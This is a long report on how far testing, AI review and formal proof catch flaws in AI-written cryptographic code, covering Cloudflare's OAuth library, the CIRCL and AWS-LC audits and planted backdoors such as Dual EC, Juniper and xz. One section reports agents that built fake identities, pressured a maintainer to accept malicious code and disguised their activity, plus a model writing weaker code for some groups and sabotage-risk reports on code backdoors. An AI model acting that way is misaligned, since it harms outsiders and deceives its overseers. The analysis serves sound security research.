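Claude first tried to protect each encryption key by encrypting it with a hash of the token. But the library already used the same hash as the token's ID and stored it next to the encrypted key, so anyone who stole the database could have decrypted the keys. According to a discussion on Hacker News, Claude had at another point stored an unprotected "backup" copy of the encryption key in the same record. The person prompting Claude noticed both problems and had them fixed.

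Tests of the library's output would probably have missed both flaws, because the data encrypted and decrypted correctly every time. An expert found them by reading the code but overlooked the unchecked return address, which a one-line test would have exposed. One plausible reason is that the bad encryption was visible in the code, while the reader had to notice that the check was absent.

A person wrote the fix for one bug because Claude had repeatedly failed to fix it, according to a note in the project's history quoted by infinitebattery, a commenter on the same site.

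*A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library*, a discussion of a review by the OAuth specialist Neil Madden, mentions incorrect handling of one login method and weak randomness in the tokens. Such weak randomness usually comes from taking a random byte, which has 256 possible values, and converting it to one of 62 letters and digits by keeping the remainder after division by 62. Since 256 is 4 × 62 + 8, eight of the characters each come from five byte values and the other 54 from only four, so each of those eight appears 25% more often than each of the others.

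The bias is far too small to help anyone guess a long token, so it was probably harmless in practice. Any test that looks at tokens one at a time would fail to detect it, but counting the characters in a few hundred tokens would reveal it.

Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* is harsher, but Ory has a commercial interest in the argument because it offers its own OAuth software. It objects that the library protects app passwords with a fast hash, compares the hashes in a way that could leak timing information, and contains a fixed key in its public code.

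These objections look weaker than the two confirmed flaws. Slow hashes protect passwords that people choose, but this library generates random ones that are too long to guess at any speed. A timing leak would at most reveal the stored hash, which is little use for recovering such a password. The fixed key, which was never meant to be secret, makes the hash that locks the encryption key different from the one that serves as an ID. This was the fix for Claude's earlier mistake.

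Cloudflare also broke one OAuth 2.1 rule on purpose. Apps use a "refresh token" to get a new access token when the old one expires, and the rule requires each refresh token either to work only once or to be cryptographically tied to the app. If a single-use token has been used and the network fails before its replacement arrives, the app is locked out for good. The library therefore keeps two refresh tokens valid at a time. It would fail a strict conformance test, and a person would have to decide whether this was a flaw or a sensible compromise.

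In the library's defence, its author, Varda, said on Hacker News that prompting Claude for about 5,000 lines, including tests and documentation, took roughly five days alongside other work. He said writing them by hand would have taken two to five times as long. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Varda as saying that implementing a well-known standard is an ideal use for AI.

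Human-written OAuth code also has a poor record. Madden's former employer, ForgeRock, had hundreds of security bugs in its OAuth software, despite careful expert review and hundreds of thousands of automated tests run on every change. That is far more than the two published flaws in Cloudflare's library, but ForgeRock's product was much larger, and a company's internal bug list is bound to be longer than a public list of vulnerabilities.

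### An Ethereum client in 72 hours

Cloudflare's library apparently had few tests for input it should reject. Ethereum's client programs have an extensive public test suite, so they are a better case for judging what happens when an agent has good tests.

Early in 2026, dapplion, a developer of the Ethereum client Lighthouse, announced an AI-written offshoot, Vibehouse. EtherWorld's *Vibehouse* reports that in under 72 hours, AI agents implemented a major planned change to how the network produces blocks of transactions. The new client passed all of Ethereum's consensus specification tests and reached finality on a test network, meaning that the computers permanently agreed on one set of records.

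Vibehouse's AI agents started from version 8.0.1 of Lighthouse, which people had built over several years, although EtherWorld calls Vibehouse fully AI-generated. dapplion's *VIBEHOUSE* describes the project as having the same core as Lighthouse, with all new code written from the Ethereum specifications. Every proposed change must pass tests on a network of several different clients before it is merged.

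This is good evidence that agents can quickly add a complicated feature to a mature program and get it to work with other clients, but much weaker evidence about security. The other clients on a test network normally follow the rules, so a client that doesn't reject oversized numbers could run there without trouble. Kamba and Sannai found three Ethereum clients that lacked a check of this kind.

There seems to be no published audit of Vibehouse and no public list of later bugs. The absence of such a list is weak evidence that the code is secure, because the project's page shows no official releases, so few people have had a reason to attack it or look closely. According to EtherWorld, dapplion began the experiment because client teams are often short of reviewers, with only one or two people trusted to approve a change. The experiment showed that agents can write the code in days, but not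 that anyone can safely do without those reviewers. Dapplion said that Lighthouse itself would keep humans in the loop.

### Seven models and 450 prompts

*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a laboratory study that counts failures on a fixed set of 150 small programming tasks involving cryptography, such as encrypting a message and storing it. Each task came in three versions. One suggested an insecure shortcut, one gave no security advice, and one asked for specific good practices. Seven models each wrote five Python programs for every version, 15,750 in all.

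Another model, GPT-4o, looked for 58 types of vulnerability in the code. This is the share of programs in which it found at least one, for five of the seven models and for all seven together:

| Model | Insecure advice | No advice | Secure advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 65% | 74% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 86% | 79% |
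| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 63% | 54% | 51% |
| All seven models | 77% | 74% | 72% |

Asking for secure code barely helped. Manolov and colleagues found that a model often avoided the mistake the prompt warned about but made a different one. For example, it might stop using a fixed starting value for encryption but still not check whether anyone had altered the message.

The absolute numbers are hard to trust because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst and Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small and older model, did best, the reverse of what most programmers would expect. A more capable model may write longer programs, which give the judge more code to flag.

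The judge, GPT-4o, also makes mistakes. Human experts checked 210 of the programs and found that about 13% of the problems it had flagged in them were not real. One recurring error was to flag code for offering longer hashes in addition to the one requested. The 58 types of problem range from reusing a value that must never repeat, which can be disastrous, to keeping a password in memory longer than necessary, which is hard to avoid in Python. The 74% rate therefore doesn't mean an attacker could break three-quarters of the programs.

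### A headline figure made of error handling

In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder for 240 programs in Rust. Half were to use AES-256-GCM and half ChaCha20-Poly1305, two standard methods that encrypt a message and detect tampering.

Only 56 of the 240 programs compiled. This is weak evidence about coding agents, because they run the compiler themselves and fix the errors. The researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, then asked for ten programs with each of 24 combinations of model, method and prompt. The ten programs from each combination are probably similar, so the effective sample size is closer to 24 than to 240.

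The researchers' checking tool flagged 32 of the 56 programs that compiled, or 57%. All 32 stop the whole program when a cryptographic operation fails. An attacker could use this flaw to crash a server by sending it a damaged message, but the flaw is common in short example programs and doesn't reveal any secrets. Only two of the 56 programs had flaws the researchers classed as critical. One had its secret key written into the code, and the other reused a nonce.

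A nonce is a number that must be different for every message encrypted with the same key. Both methods use the key and the nonce to produce a stream of random-looking digits and combine it with the message. In a decimal version, the program could add each digit of the stream to a digit of the message and keep only the last digit of the sum:

| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 412 | 615 |
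| Stream (same nonce) | 739 | 739 |
| Encrypted | 141 | 344 |

An eavesdropper who subtracts the encrypted messages digit by digit gets 203, which is also the difference between the originals. Anyone who knows or guesses the first message can then work out the second. Reuse can also let an attacker forge messages.

Each message still decrypts correctly, so a test that encrypts and then decrypts will pass. Known-answer tests also miss the flaw, because they supply the nonce themselves. To catch it, a tester would have to encrypt two messages and check that the nonces differ. CodeQL, a widely used tool for finding security flaws in source code, also missed the nonce reuse. Its only two warnings across the 56 programs were false alarms.

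When the study asked models to reason about security before writing the program, only 7% of the programs compiled, compared with 35% when the prompt simply asked for the code. The models often described the need for a fresh nonce and then got the function call wrong. An agent with a compiler would probably fix these errors too.

### Using a lock and building one

The models in these studies are now old. OpenAI has since moved from GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both Gemini 2.5 models also have successors. No comparable study of cryptographic code seems to cover the strongest models of late 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from Sion and April's small web services, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 got right every time, but these involved payments and permissions rather than cryptography.

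A bigger limitation is that the studies mostly measure whether a model uses cryptography properly, not whether it can implement it. The Rust prompts named the library to use, so the models never had to write AES themselves. A reused nonce or a key in the source code is a mistake in the program that calls the library, and it would be there even if the library had no flaws.

Misuse is the more common of the two mistakes in human code, as Lazar and colleagues found, so these studies measure an important problem. But their results can't be used to predict whether an agent that implements ML-KEM from FIPS 203 will leave out the modulus check. Cloudflare's library is an intermediate case, because Claude implemented a security protocol from its specification but called existing functions for the encryption. The best-known direct attempt to have agents write cryptographic functions is probably in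 SpecBench, where it is one program out of 30.

### Code that works and is still insecure

SusVibes, a benchmark from December 2025, is closer to an agent's ordinary work. It uses 200 feature requests from real open-source projects and has separate tests for whether each solution works and whether it is secure. A coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%. About five out of six solutions that passed the functional tests therefore failed the security tests.

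This large gap confirms that passing functional tests is weak evidence of security on tasks like these. It doesn't show that agents are worse than people, because the researchers selected the 200 requests for having led human programmers to introduce a vulnerability. The original human solutions were therefore all insecure, so 10.5% is technically an improvement. Both people and agents would presumably do much better on a random sample of feature requests.

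Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar counts published vulnerabilities that came from AI-written code, which it identifies by the traces AI tools leave in a project's history. Unlike benchmarks, this method finds flaws that reached real users.

The count is less useful for measuring how safe the code is, because nobody knows how much AI-written code there is. If the count triples in a year while agents write five times as much code, the rate of vulnerabilities has fallen by 40%. The count also rises when more tools label their work, and it misses flaws in code that developers pasted in without a label. Flaws also take time to surface, often years in cryptographic libraries, and most AI-written code is new.

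### Are agents worse than people?

No published study seems to have given human programmers and current coding agents the same cryptographic specification and compared the flaws in their code. The available comparisons all differ from such a study in an important way.

Elsayed and colleagues mention an older finding that 88% of 11,748 Android apps misused at least one cryptographic function. This shows that people make these mistakes too, but a whole app has many more places to go wrong than a short program written for a study. They and Manolov and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The experiment gave both groups the same tasks, but it tested an early assistant that suggested code to a person, not a coding agent.

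A rough comparison of AI-written and human-written code would not be hard. Symbolic Software has run its conformance suite on 14 implementations of ML-KEM, most of them written largely or entirely by people. Someone could have several agents write ML-KEM from FIPS 203 and run the same tests on their programs. A model may have learned from the public suite and implementations, so a fairer comparison would have human teams and agents start work on a new specification on the same day. The same auditors would then spend equal time on each program without knowing who wrote it.

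## Can tests catch a flaw planted on purpose?

As far as anyone knows, Cloudflare's library lacked two checks by mistake, and a test with the right bad input would have exposed either gap. But Wycheproof and NIST's test server are open to everyone, so an author who wants a flaw to go unnoticed can run the same tests as the checker and deliver only code that passes.

### A flaw that chance did not place

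Suppose the door lock takes 32-byte codes and also opens for a second code that only the lock's author knows. A trillion random tests would have about a 1 in 10^65 chance of finding that second code.

Carry errors can also be very rare, but they cluster around boundary values, so testers know where to look. Someone who plants a flaw can choose which inputs trigger it, so edge cases are no more likely to reveal it than other inputs.

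The rule of three doesn't help, because a flaw triggered by only one secret code out of 2^256 has a failure rate below any bound that testing could set. Random testing can rule out planted flaws that random inputs often trigger, but it gives no assurance about the rest.

### When there is only one right answer

According to *SoK*, a survey of the field (Yeh, 2025), research on this problem goes back to 1996, when Adam Young and Moti Yung introduced what they called kleptography. Much of this research is about what a tester can learn from black-box testing, which means running a program without reading its code.

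A specification often allows exactly one output for each input. This is true of hash functions and of ML-KEM's decapsulation, where the private key and ciphertext together determine the shared secret. A test can then catch any deviation if it includes the affected input and the correct output.

Comparing the program with a trusted implementation on randomly generated keys can show that it is right on nearly all the keys honest users generate, but not that it is right on an input an attacker has written by hand.

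Theorists call the tester a watchdog and consider several versions of it. The weakest is a laboratory that tests the program once, before release. A stronger one also sees the messages that the program handles in use, so it can check the program's output on an input the attacker sent. The strongest sees users' secret keys as well, which few users would accept. A developer can get some of the protection of the stronger versions by running two implementations side by side in use and raising an alarm when their outputs differ. This works only if both are supposed to give the same output, and the alarm may come after the attack.

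### When many answers are right

Most encryption mixes in a random number so that the same message looks different each time. Each message therefore has many correct outputs, and checking them one by one is not enough.

If a program calculates six-digit login codes from a secret that its author kept a copy of, the author can predict every code it issues. A tester without the secret sees only valid, random-looking codes, in which each digit appears equally often over a million codes.

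*Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) defines a measure of how well a tester can detect a planted flaw in encryption where both sides share one secret key. Someone replaces the original program with a substitute that leaks information to the substitute's author. A tester receives encrypted messages from one of the two programs and guesses which one produced them. The tester's advantage is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of a correct guess, so it is 0 for someone who flips a coin and 1 for someone who is always right.

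The tester in this game knows the users' keys but not the secret inside the substitute. Bellare and colleagues proved that most common randomised encryption methods allow a substitute that reveals the user's key to its author. All messages still decrypt normally, and no practical tester can do much better than guessing whether the substitute is present. Since the proof covers every practical black-box test, a better test suite wouldn't solve the problem.

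A specification can require a random number, but the program's outward behaviour "will never reveal if uniform random bits were used", as the three put it. A tester can run a generator many times and look for repeats, which would catch a flaw like the one behind Debian's weak keys, but not a generator that is predictable only to someone with a secret.

### Taking away the program's choices

The most direct defence is to give the program no choice of ciphertext. Bellare and colleagues studied encryption methods with "unique ciphertexts", where only one ciphertext decrypts to a given message under a given key and at a given position in the conversation. If the third message is "pay 50" and its only valid ciphertext is 7291, a substitute program can either send 7291, as the honest program would, or send something that the recipient can't decrypt correctly. As long as every message decrypts correctly,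 the attacker has exactly zero advantage in telling the two programs apart. Both sides count the messages so that the same text sent twice doesn't produce the same ciphertext.

Making the honest program deterministic, so that it always gives the same output for the same input, isn't enough, because the recipient's program might also accept ciphertexts that the honest sender would never produce. A substitute could choose among them. The recipient wouldn't notice, but a tester who holds the key could expose this by recalculating each output with a second implementation.

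The guarantee also depends on the substitute never sending a message that fails to decrypt. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015), in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, argued that this assumption limits the attacker artificially and severely. A program that misbehaves only on one very rare input violates the assumption but would almost certainly pass its tests, because they are unlikely to include that input. Bellare and colleagues' model also leaves out timing, so a program could send perfect ciphertexts and leak the key through the delays between them.

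Deterministic methods are easier to test but not always safer to use. NIST's standard for ML-DSA signatures allows both deterministic and randomised signing but makes the randomised version the default, because deterministic signing is harder to protect against side channels and deliberately induced hardware faults.

Another defence is to keep the randomness but let the tester supply it, as ML-KEM's internal functions allow. Each test then has one right answer instead of many, but the random number generator remains untested.

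A third idea is to build the generator separately from the rest of the program. The rest is then deterministic, so a tester can compare it with other implementations. The program can also hash the generator's bytes before using them, which breaks up any hidden structure. But hashing can't make predictable bytes unpredictable. A generator with only 32,768 possible outputs still has at most 32,768 after hashing.

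Combining two random number generators helps protect against an author who can predict the output of one. Suppose each generator produces a decimal digit and the program keeps the last digit of their sum. If the first generator's author knows it will produce a 7, they still can't predict the result at all, as long as the second digit is random and chosen independently. Two generators written by the same coding agent might not meet that condition.

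In *Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary*, Russell, Tang and colleagues developed encryption meant to stay secure even if an attacker supplied the implementation. They noted that earlier results had needed trusted components or other limits on the attacker. All of these defences change the software's design, so developers have to adopt them before testing starts.

### Dual EC and the Juniper incident

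The best-documented case of a predictable random number generator is Dual EC DRBG, which the US National Security Agency designed and NIST standardised in 2006. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that anyone who knew a secret number linking its two public constants could predict all later output after seeing a little of it. As far as is publicly known, the output is secure against everyone else. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the agency had engineered this weakness, and NIST withdrew its recommendation.

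The weakness was in the standard itself, so no conformance suite could have exposed it. A program that followed the standard exactly would pass every test.

Juniper Networks used Dual EC in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Many organisations used these devices for encrypted connections between offices (VPNs). In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reconstructed what happened from dozens of versions of the software. From 2008, Juniper used its own value for one of the constants. In 2012, someone changed Juniper's source code to replace that value with another. Whoever knew the secret number for the new constant could then decrypt VPN traffic from a recording alone. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed this by putting their own constant into a real device and decrypting its connections.

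ScreenOS had a built-in known-answer test for Dual EC. The intruder changed the expected answer along with the constant, so the test kept passing. Juniper found the change more than three years later, in December 2015, during an internal code review.

Checkoway and colleagues conclude that no testing the company might have done would have detected the change. This is true of tests of the device's random-looking output, but seems too strong for all tests. The known-answer test depended on the constant, so its expected answer had to change too. If Juniper had kept a copy of the old answer where the intruder couldn't edit it, comparing the two would have revealed the change. A coding agent with permission to edit its own tests could likewise change an expected answer to match flawed code.

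A programming error from 2008 meant that a second, conventional generator in ScreenOS never ran in the default configuration. Yet Juniper said in 2013 that Dual EC was harmless in ScreenOS because this second generator processed Dual EC's output before anything else used it. The laboratory that evaluated the product for NIST's FIPS certification missed the error, as did several experienced researchers who were looking for a bug in that routine. Checkoway and colleagues suggest that measuring test coverage might have revealed it. Even line coverage could have been enough, since the code that called the second generator never ran.

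The 2012 change was clearly deliberate, but the motive behind the 2008 release is much harder to determine. In that release, Juniper's own engineers, as far as anyone knows, added Dual EC and made several other changes, four of which were each necessary for the attack. That pattern looks suspicious, but no one can tell from the software why the engineers made the changes, and Juniper has declined to explain.

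### Two lines in Linux

In November 2003, someone broke into a server that held a copy of the Linux kernel's source code and added two lines to it. The lines, which looked like a routine error check, would have given full control of the machine to any program that called a common function with an unusual combination of options.

A conformance suite would probably have missed this flaw. A test would have had to use that exact combination, and even then the function would have returned a normal result. The tester would also have had to check whether the calling program had gained new privileges, which few people would think to do after an unrelated request.

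The developers discovered the change because the server held only a copy of the code. They kept the master version in another system, and an automatic check found that one file no longer matched it. Programmers then read the two lines and worked out what they did. The change never reached the master version, and nobody has publicly identified who made it.

### Half a second in xz

The xz tools compress files on most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on them for more than two years and gained the authority to publish new versions. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a planted flaw. On some Linux systems, the remote login program (SSH) loads xz's library indirectly, and the flaw let the holder of a particular secret key run commands there without logging in.

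Tests of compression would have passed because xz still compressed files correctly. Tests of SSH would have passed too, since ordinary users could log in and wrong passwords still failed. A tester couldn't have found the input that activates the backdoor by chance, because producing it required the secret key.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and using too much processor time. He also remembered that a memory-checking tool had given an odd warning during automated tests of PostgreSQL a few weeks earlier. He investigated and published his findings on 29 March 2024, when the flawed versions had mostly reached only test editions of Linux.

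Testing therefore helped, but not through a conformance suite. The clues were a slowdown and a memory warning in tests of a different program. Neither was a wrong output, and a more careful attacker might have avoided both.

A comparison like the one that exposed the attempted Linux backdoor in 2003 could also have helped, because part of the malicious code was in the packages that Jia Tan released but not in the project's public source code. However, release packages often contained extra generated files at the time, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious. The rest of the malicious code was in the public source, disguised as test data, which reviewers have little reason to read closely.

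### A model that wrote weaker code for some customers

The public evidence about AI models includes some striking patterns in the code they write, but a pattern doesn't establish intent.

The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added an irrelevant phrase about who the code was for. They tried 121 variations of the phrase and ran each task five times per variation, for a total of 30,250 responses per model. A second language model scored each response for security. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also scored.

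Without such a phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were vulnerable. References to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

The Tibet figure alone could be due to chance. Each variation has 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate of 19%. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 35, or three or four times in 120 comparisons. The stronger evidence is that the significant results CrowdStrike highlights cluster around subjects that are politically sensitive in China, which chance would not explain.

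In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked the model for a complete website for a Uyghur group. The model produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administration page, but anyone could open the administration page without logging in. Requests for a football fan club's site led to less serious flaws. Feature tests would have passed on the Uyghur site, but a single attempt to open the administration page without a password would have exposed the problem. A developer who evaluated the model only on neutral tasks would have underestimated the risk.

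CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. It suggests instead that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities, which affected its code. CrowdStrike had too little information to test this explanation.

Ordinary differences between prompts can have a similar effect. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models wrote vulnerable code more often as requests became less clear, complete and consistent. A higher flaw rate under some condition is a good reason to test under that condition, but it can come from bias or confusion rather than deliberate sabotage. Telling these apart takes other evidence, such as the model's reasoning or what it does next.

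### Agents that submitted malicious code

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI discovered the activity separately, when its security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic. AISI credits human judgment and ordinary security practice with preventing the worst outcomes, and its account does not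 mention the project's tests.

This was deliberate in the sense that the agent took a series of steps towards getting harmful code accepted. But AISI notes that it had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and that some runs had a faulty prompt that made the agent believe the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI also can't be certain when the agent understood that it was affecting the real world.

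In a separate incident that Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, but there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. The model still took offensive actions when Anthropic altered the transcript to make it more obvious that the environment was real.

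In both incidents, the agent aimed the malicious code at outsiders. There seems to be no public case of an agent secretly planting a flaw in software its own user had asked it to write, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. However, a well-hidden flaw might have gone undetected.

### What Anthropic's risk reports conclude

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic was concerned, among other things, that models writing large amounts of critical code for AI companies or governments could insert security flaws and exploit them later.

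The report's case that the risk was very low depended partly on the model being unable to undermine Anthropic's tests of its behaviour. One reason given for that inability was the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, a reason that gets weaker as models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted version of the report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence was generally presented clearly, but that some parts would have benefited from more analysis.

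In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview and listed "code backdoors to help future misaligned models" as one of six main routes to serious harm. Misaligned models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic again judged the overall risk very low, but higher than for its earlier models. By August it had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

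These ratings are a company's judgments about its own models, and they cover several kinds of harm. Someone reviewing a cryptographic library written by an agent can't convert "low" into a probability that the library contains a planted flaw.

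## What do AI review and formal proof add to testing?

A test shows how a program handles one input. A reviewer can notice a flaw in the code without having the input that triggers it, and a proof can cover every input. Review and proof both used to take a lot of expert time, which AI is starting to replace.

### Seven bugs in Cloudflare's CIRCL

In July 2026, the auditing firm zkSecurity published seven bugs that its AI tools had found in CIRCL, Cloudflare's library of experimental and post-quantum cryptography. According to zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1*, language models working from the firm's expert instructions found six, and zkao, an audit agent the firm is developing, found the seventh. People checked each bug before the firm reported it.

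One bug was in threshold RSA, which splits a private signing key among several people so that, for example, any three of five can sign together. The software makes the key the constant term of a polynomial and gives each person the polynomial's value at a different point. If the key is 5 and the polynomial is 5 + 3*x* + 2*x*², person 1 gets 10, person 2 gets 19 and person 3 gets 32. Any three people's values determine the polynomial, and therefore the key.

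To calculate a person's share, the program needs powers of that person's number. CIRCL calculated them in floating point, which rounds numbers to about 16 significant digits, so powers above about 9 × 10^15 could be slightly wrong, and so could the shares. In zkSecurity's example, 27 of 100 people must sign, which requires calculating 100^26. That number is also far too big for the 64-bit integer in which the program stored the result.

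With 14 or fewer people, the powers never reach that size, because the largest is 14^13, about 8 × 10^14. Tests with a handful of people would therefore have passed.

The code that combines the signatures had a separate bug that affected much smaller groups. The code divided before it multiplied and threw away the remainder. If people 1, 3 and 5 sign, one step should give 120 × 15 ÷ 8 = 225. The program rounded 15 ÷ 8 down to 1 first and got 120. For people 1, 2 and 3 the division is always exact, so a test that used only the first three people would have passed.

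The most serious bug was in attribute-based encryption, where the sender sets a rule about who can read a message, such as "works in finance AND is in the US". The program should split the message's secret between the two conditions. For a secret of 40, it might choose 17 at random and make the other part 23. CIRCL chose the random number but then overwrote it, so the first condition got 40 and the second got 0. The library also starts every rule with an extra condition that all users meet, joined to the rest by AND, so any user could recover the secret for any message. Intended readers could still decrypt their messages, since 40 + 0 is also 40, so tests of normal decryption would have passed.

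Cloudflare fixed all seven bugs in its public code. That is stronger evidence than zkSecurity's own account, since the firm sells audits. These are the severity ratings that zkSecurity reports:

| Bug | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold RSA: inaccurate powers | Critical | Low |
| Threshold RSA: overflow and early division | High | Medium |
| Equality proof: forger can choose how hard it is to fake | High | Low |
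| Equality proof: program ignores a minus sign | High | Low |
| Combined signatures: no check for repeated messages | Medium | High |
| HPKE encryption: no check for a missing shared key | Medium | Medium |
| Attribute-based encryption: broken AND | Critical | Critical |

The AI rated four bugs as more severe than Cloudflare did, and one as less severe. For that one, it found the missing check and the well-known attack that follows from it, but treated the check as the calling program's responsibility. Cloudflare's ratings depend partly on whether its own services use the code, so a bug it rates "low" could be serious for someone else.

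Models with expert instructions found six bugs, five by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.3. When zkSecurity repeated the scan a few weeks later with newer versions, the GPT model found more bugs and the Claude model mostly confirmed them. It seems unwise to rely on one model for review, or to assume that the best reviewer a month ago is still the best.

### Thirteen issues in Amazon's libraries

AISLE, an AI security company now part of Cohere, did something similar with two Amazon libraries. Rogers's *Using AISLE to Find Vulnerabilities in Amazon's Crypto Stack* lists eight issues in AWS-LC, a general cryptographic library, and five in s2n-tls, which secures network connections. Amazon treated three of the 13 as vulnerabilities and fixed the other ten as ordinary bugs. Amazon also found another vulnerability while working on the reports.

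One of the vulnerabilities was in the code that checked files signed by several people. The program went through the signers' certificates in a loop, but the line that verified a certificate came after the loop instead of inside it, so the program verified only the last one. It handled files with one signer correctly, as well as files with several trusted signers. To catch the bug, a test would have needed a file with an untrusted signer followed by a trusted one.

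Another vulnerability was a timing leak in AWS-LC's implementation of AES-CCM, an encryption method that attaches a tamper-revealing tag to each message. AWS-LC stopped comparing tags at the first wrong byte, as the door lock stops at the first wrong digit. AISLE sells its analyser too, but in their own advisory, in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2026), the maintainers thank Rogers for working with them on this flaw.

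CIRCL and AWS-LC had both passed every post-quantum test that the Crucible suite could run on them, but the AI tools found bugs in other parts of their code. None of the seven CIRCL bugs was in ML-KEM or ML-DSA. In AWS-LC, only one bug was close to the tested code, in the general interface through which programs use methods such as ML-KEM. A table entry pointed to a function meant for a different kind of key, so a program that requested an operation called "derive" could crash. ML-KEM has no such operation, so there is no reason for a conformance suite to test it.

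### Sorting real bugs from false ones

A list of confirmed bugs doesn't show how many false reports people had to read to find them. zkSecurity scanned more than 200 cryptographic projects and got over a thousand candidate findings. It says checking them is now its biggest bottleneck.

The Ethereum Foundation's security team had the same experience. Its agents found real bugs, including one that let an attacker remotely crash networking software used by Ethereum clients. But *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) says that most of the agents' reports were wrong, duplicates or out of scope. The team counts a report as a finding only if it comes with a self-contained demonstration that someone else can run to reproduce the failure on the real code.

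Even a working demonstration can mislead. Baxevanis describes three false findings that keep coming up:

- The program crashes only in a debug build, a version with extra checks that programmers use during development. In the version people actually run, a number wraps around and nothing crashes.
- The demonstration builds an internal value by hand that no attacker could produce, because earlier checks would reject it.
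- The agent proves something that is trivially true or too weak to matter. For the door lock, this could be a proof that the function always returns either "accept" or "reject", which the flawed version does as well.

Baxevanis also found that agents exaggerate severity and do badly on bugs that only a sequence of individually valid steps can trigger. BLAKE's bug was roughly of this kind, since triggering it required a short piece of a message followed by a longer one. For such bugs, Baxevanis recommends having the agent suggest sequences and running them through an ordinary test program.

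On mature code that experts had already audited heavily, almost none of the agents' findings held up when checked. More held up on less-examined code and even on formally verified code, where the proof often covers a model of the program rather than the program itself. Baxevanis gives no acceptance rates because they would depend mostly on the code being reviewed.

### When a test has already failed

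False findings are less of a problem when a failing test already shows a bug. Valsorda describes three such trials in *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography*. He had written ML-DSA for the Go language in four days, but his program rejected every valid signature. After half an hour of looking for the cause, he gave the problem to Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.1.

It found the bug within minutes. The program was taking the leading part of a number twice. In decimal, this is like taking the thousands digit of 4,821, which is 4, and then taking the thousands digit of 4, which is 0.

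Valsorda then gave Claude an older version of his code, from before he had fixed two bugs in the signing routine. Claude found one of them, a pair of wrong constants, in less time than the hour or two he had needed, but stopped there although the tests still failed. The other bug, a value that was 32 bits long instead of 32 bytes, had been easier for Valsorda, but a new Claude session took some wrong turns before finding it.

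He threw away Claude's first fix and wrote his own. He also points out that this use requires little trust, because he only needs Claude to tell him where the bug is and can judge the rest himself. Anthropic had given him several months of free access but hadn't asked him to write about it.

Claude succeeded in all three trials, which is impressive for a model now well behind the best. But it knew from the failing tests that there was a bug, and in two of the trials the tests also included the correct output. If a bug causes no test to fail, as with a missing modulus check, nobody would know to look for it.

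### Using agents to find gaps in test suites

Agents can also look for gaps in the tests themselves. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,375 programs that had passed the hidden tests of AtCoder, a programming contest site. Five agents wrote new tests for the same 106 problems, with up to 50 inputs per problem. Each agent saw the problem and one accepted solution, but not the hidden tests or the programs being examined.

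Together, the five agents' tests exposed 906 faulty programs, or 4.4% of the total. The study's figure of 2.9% is for one agent, OpenAI's Codex, which exposed 589. The other four exposed between 514 and 597 each, so even the best agent missed about a third of the 906.

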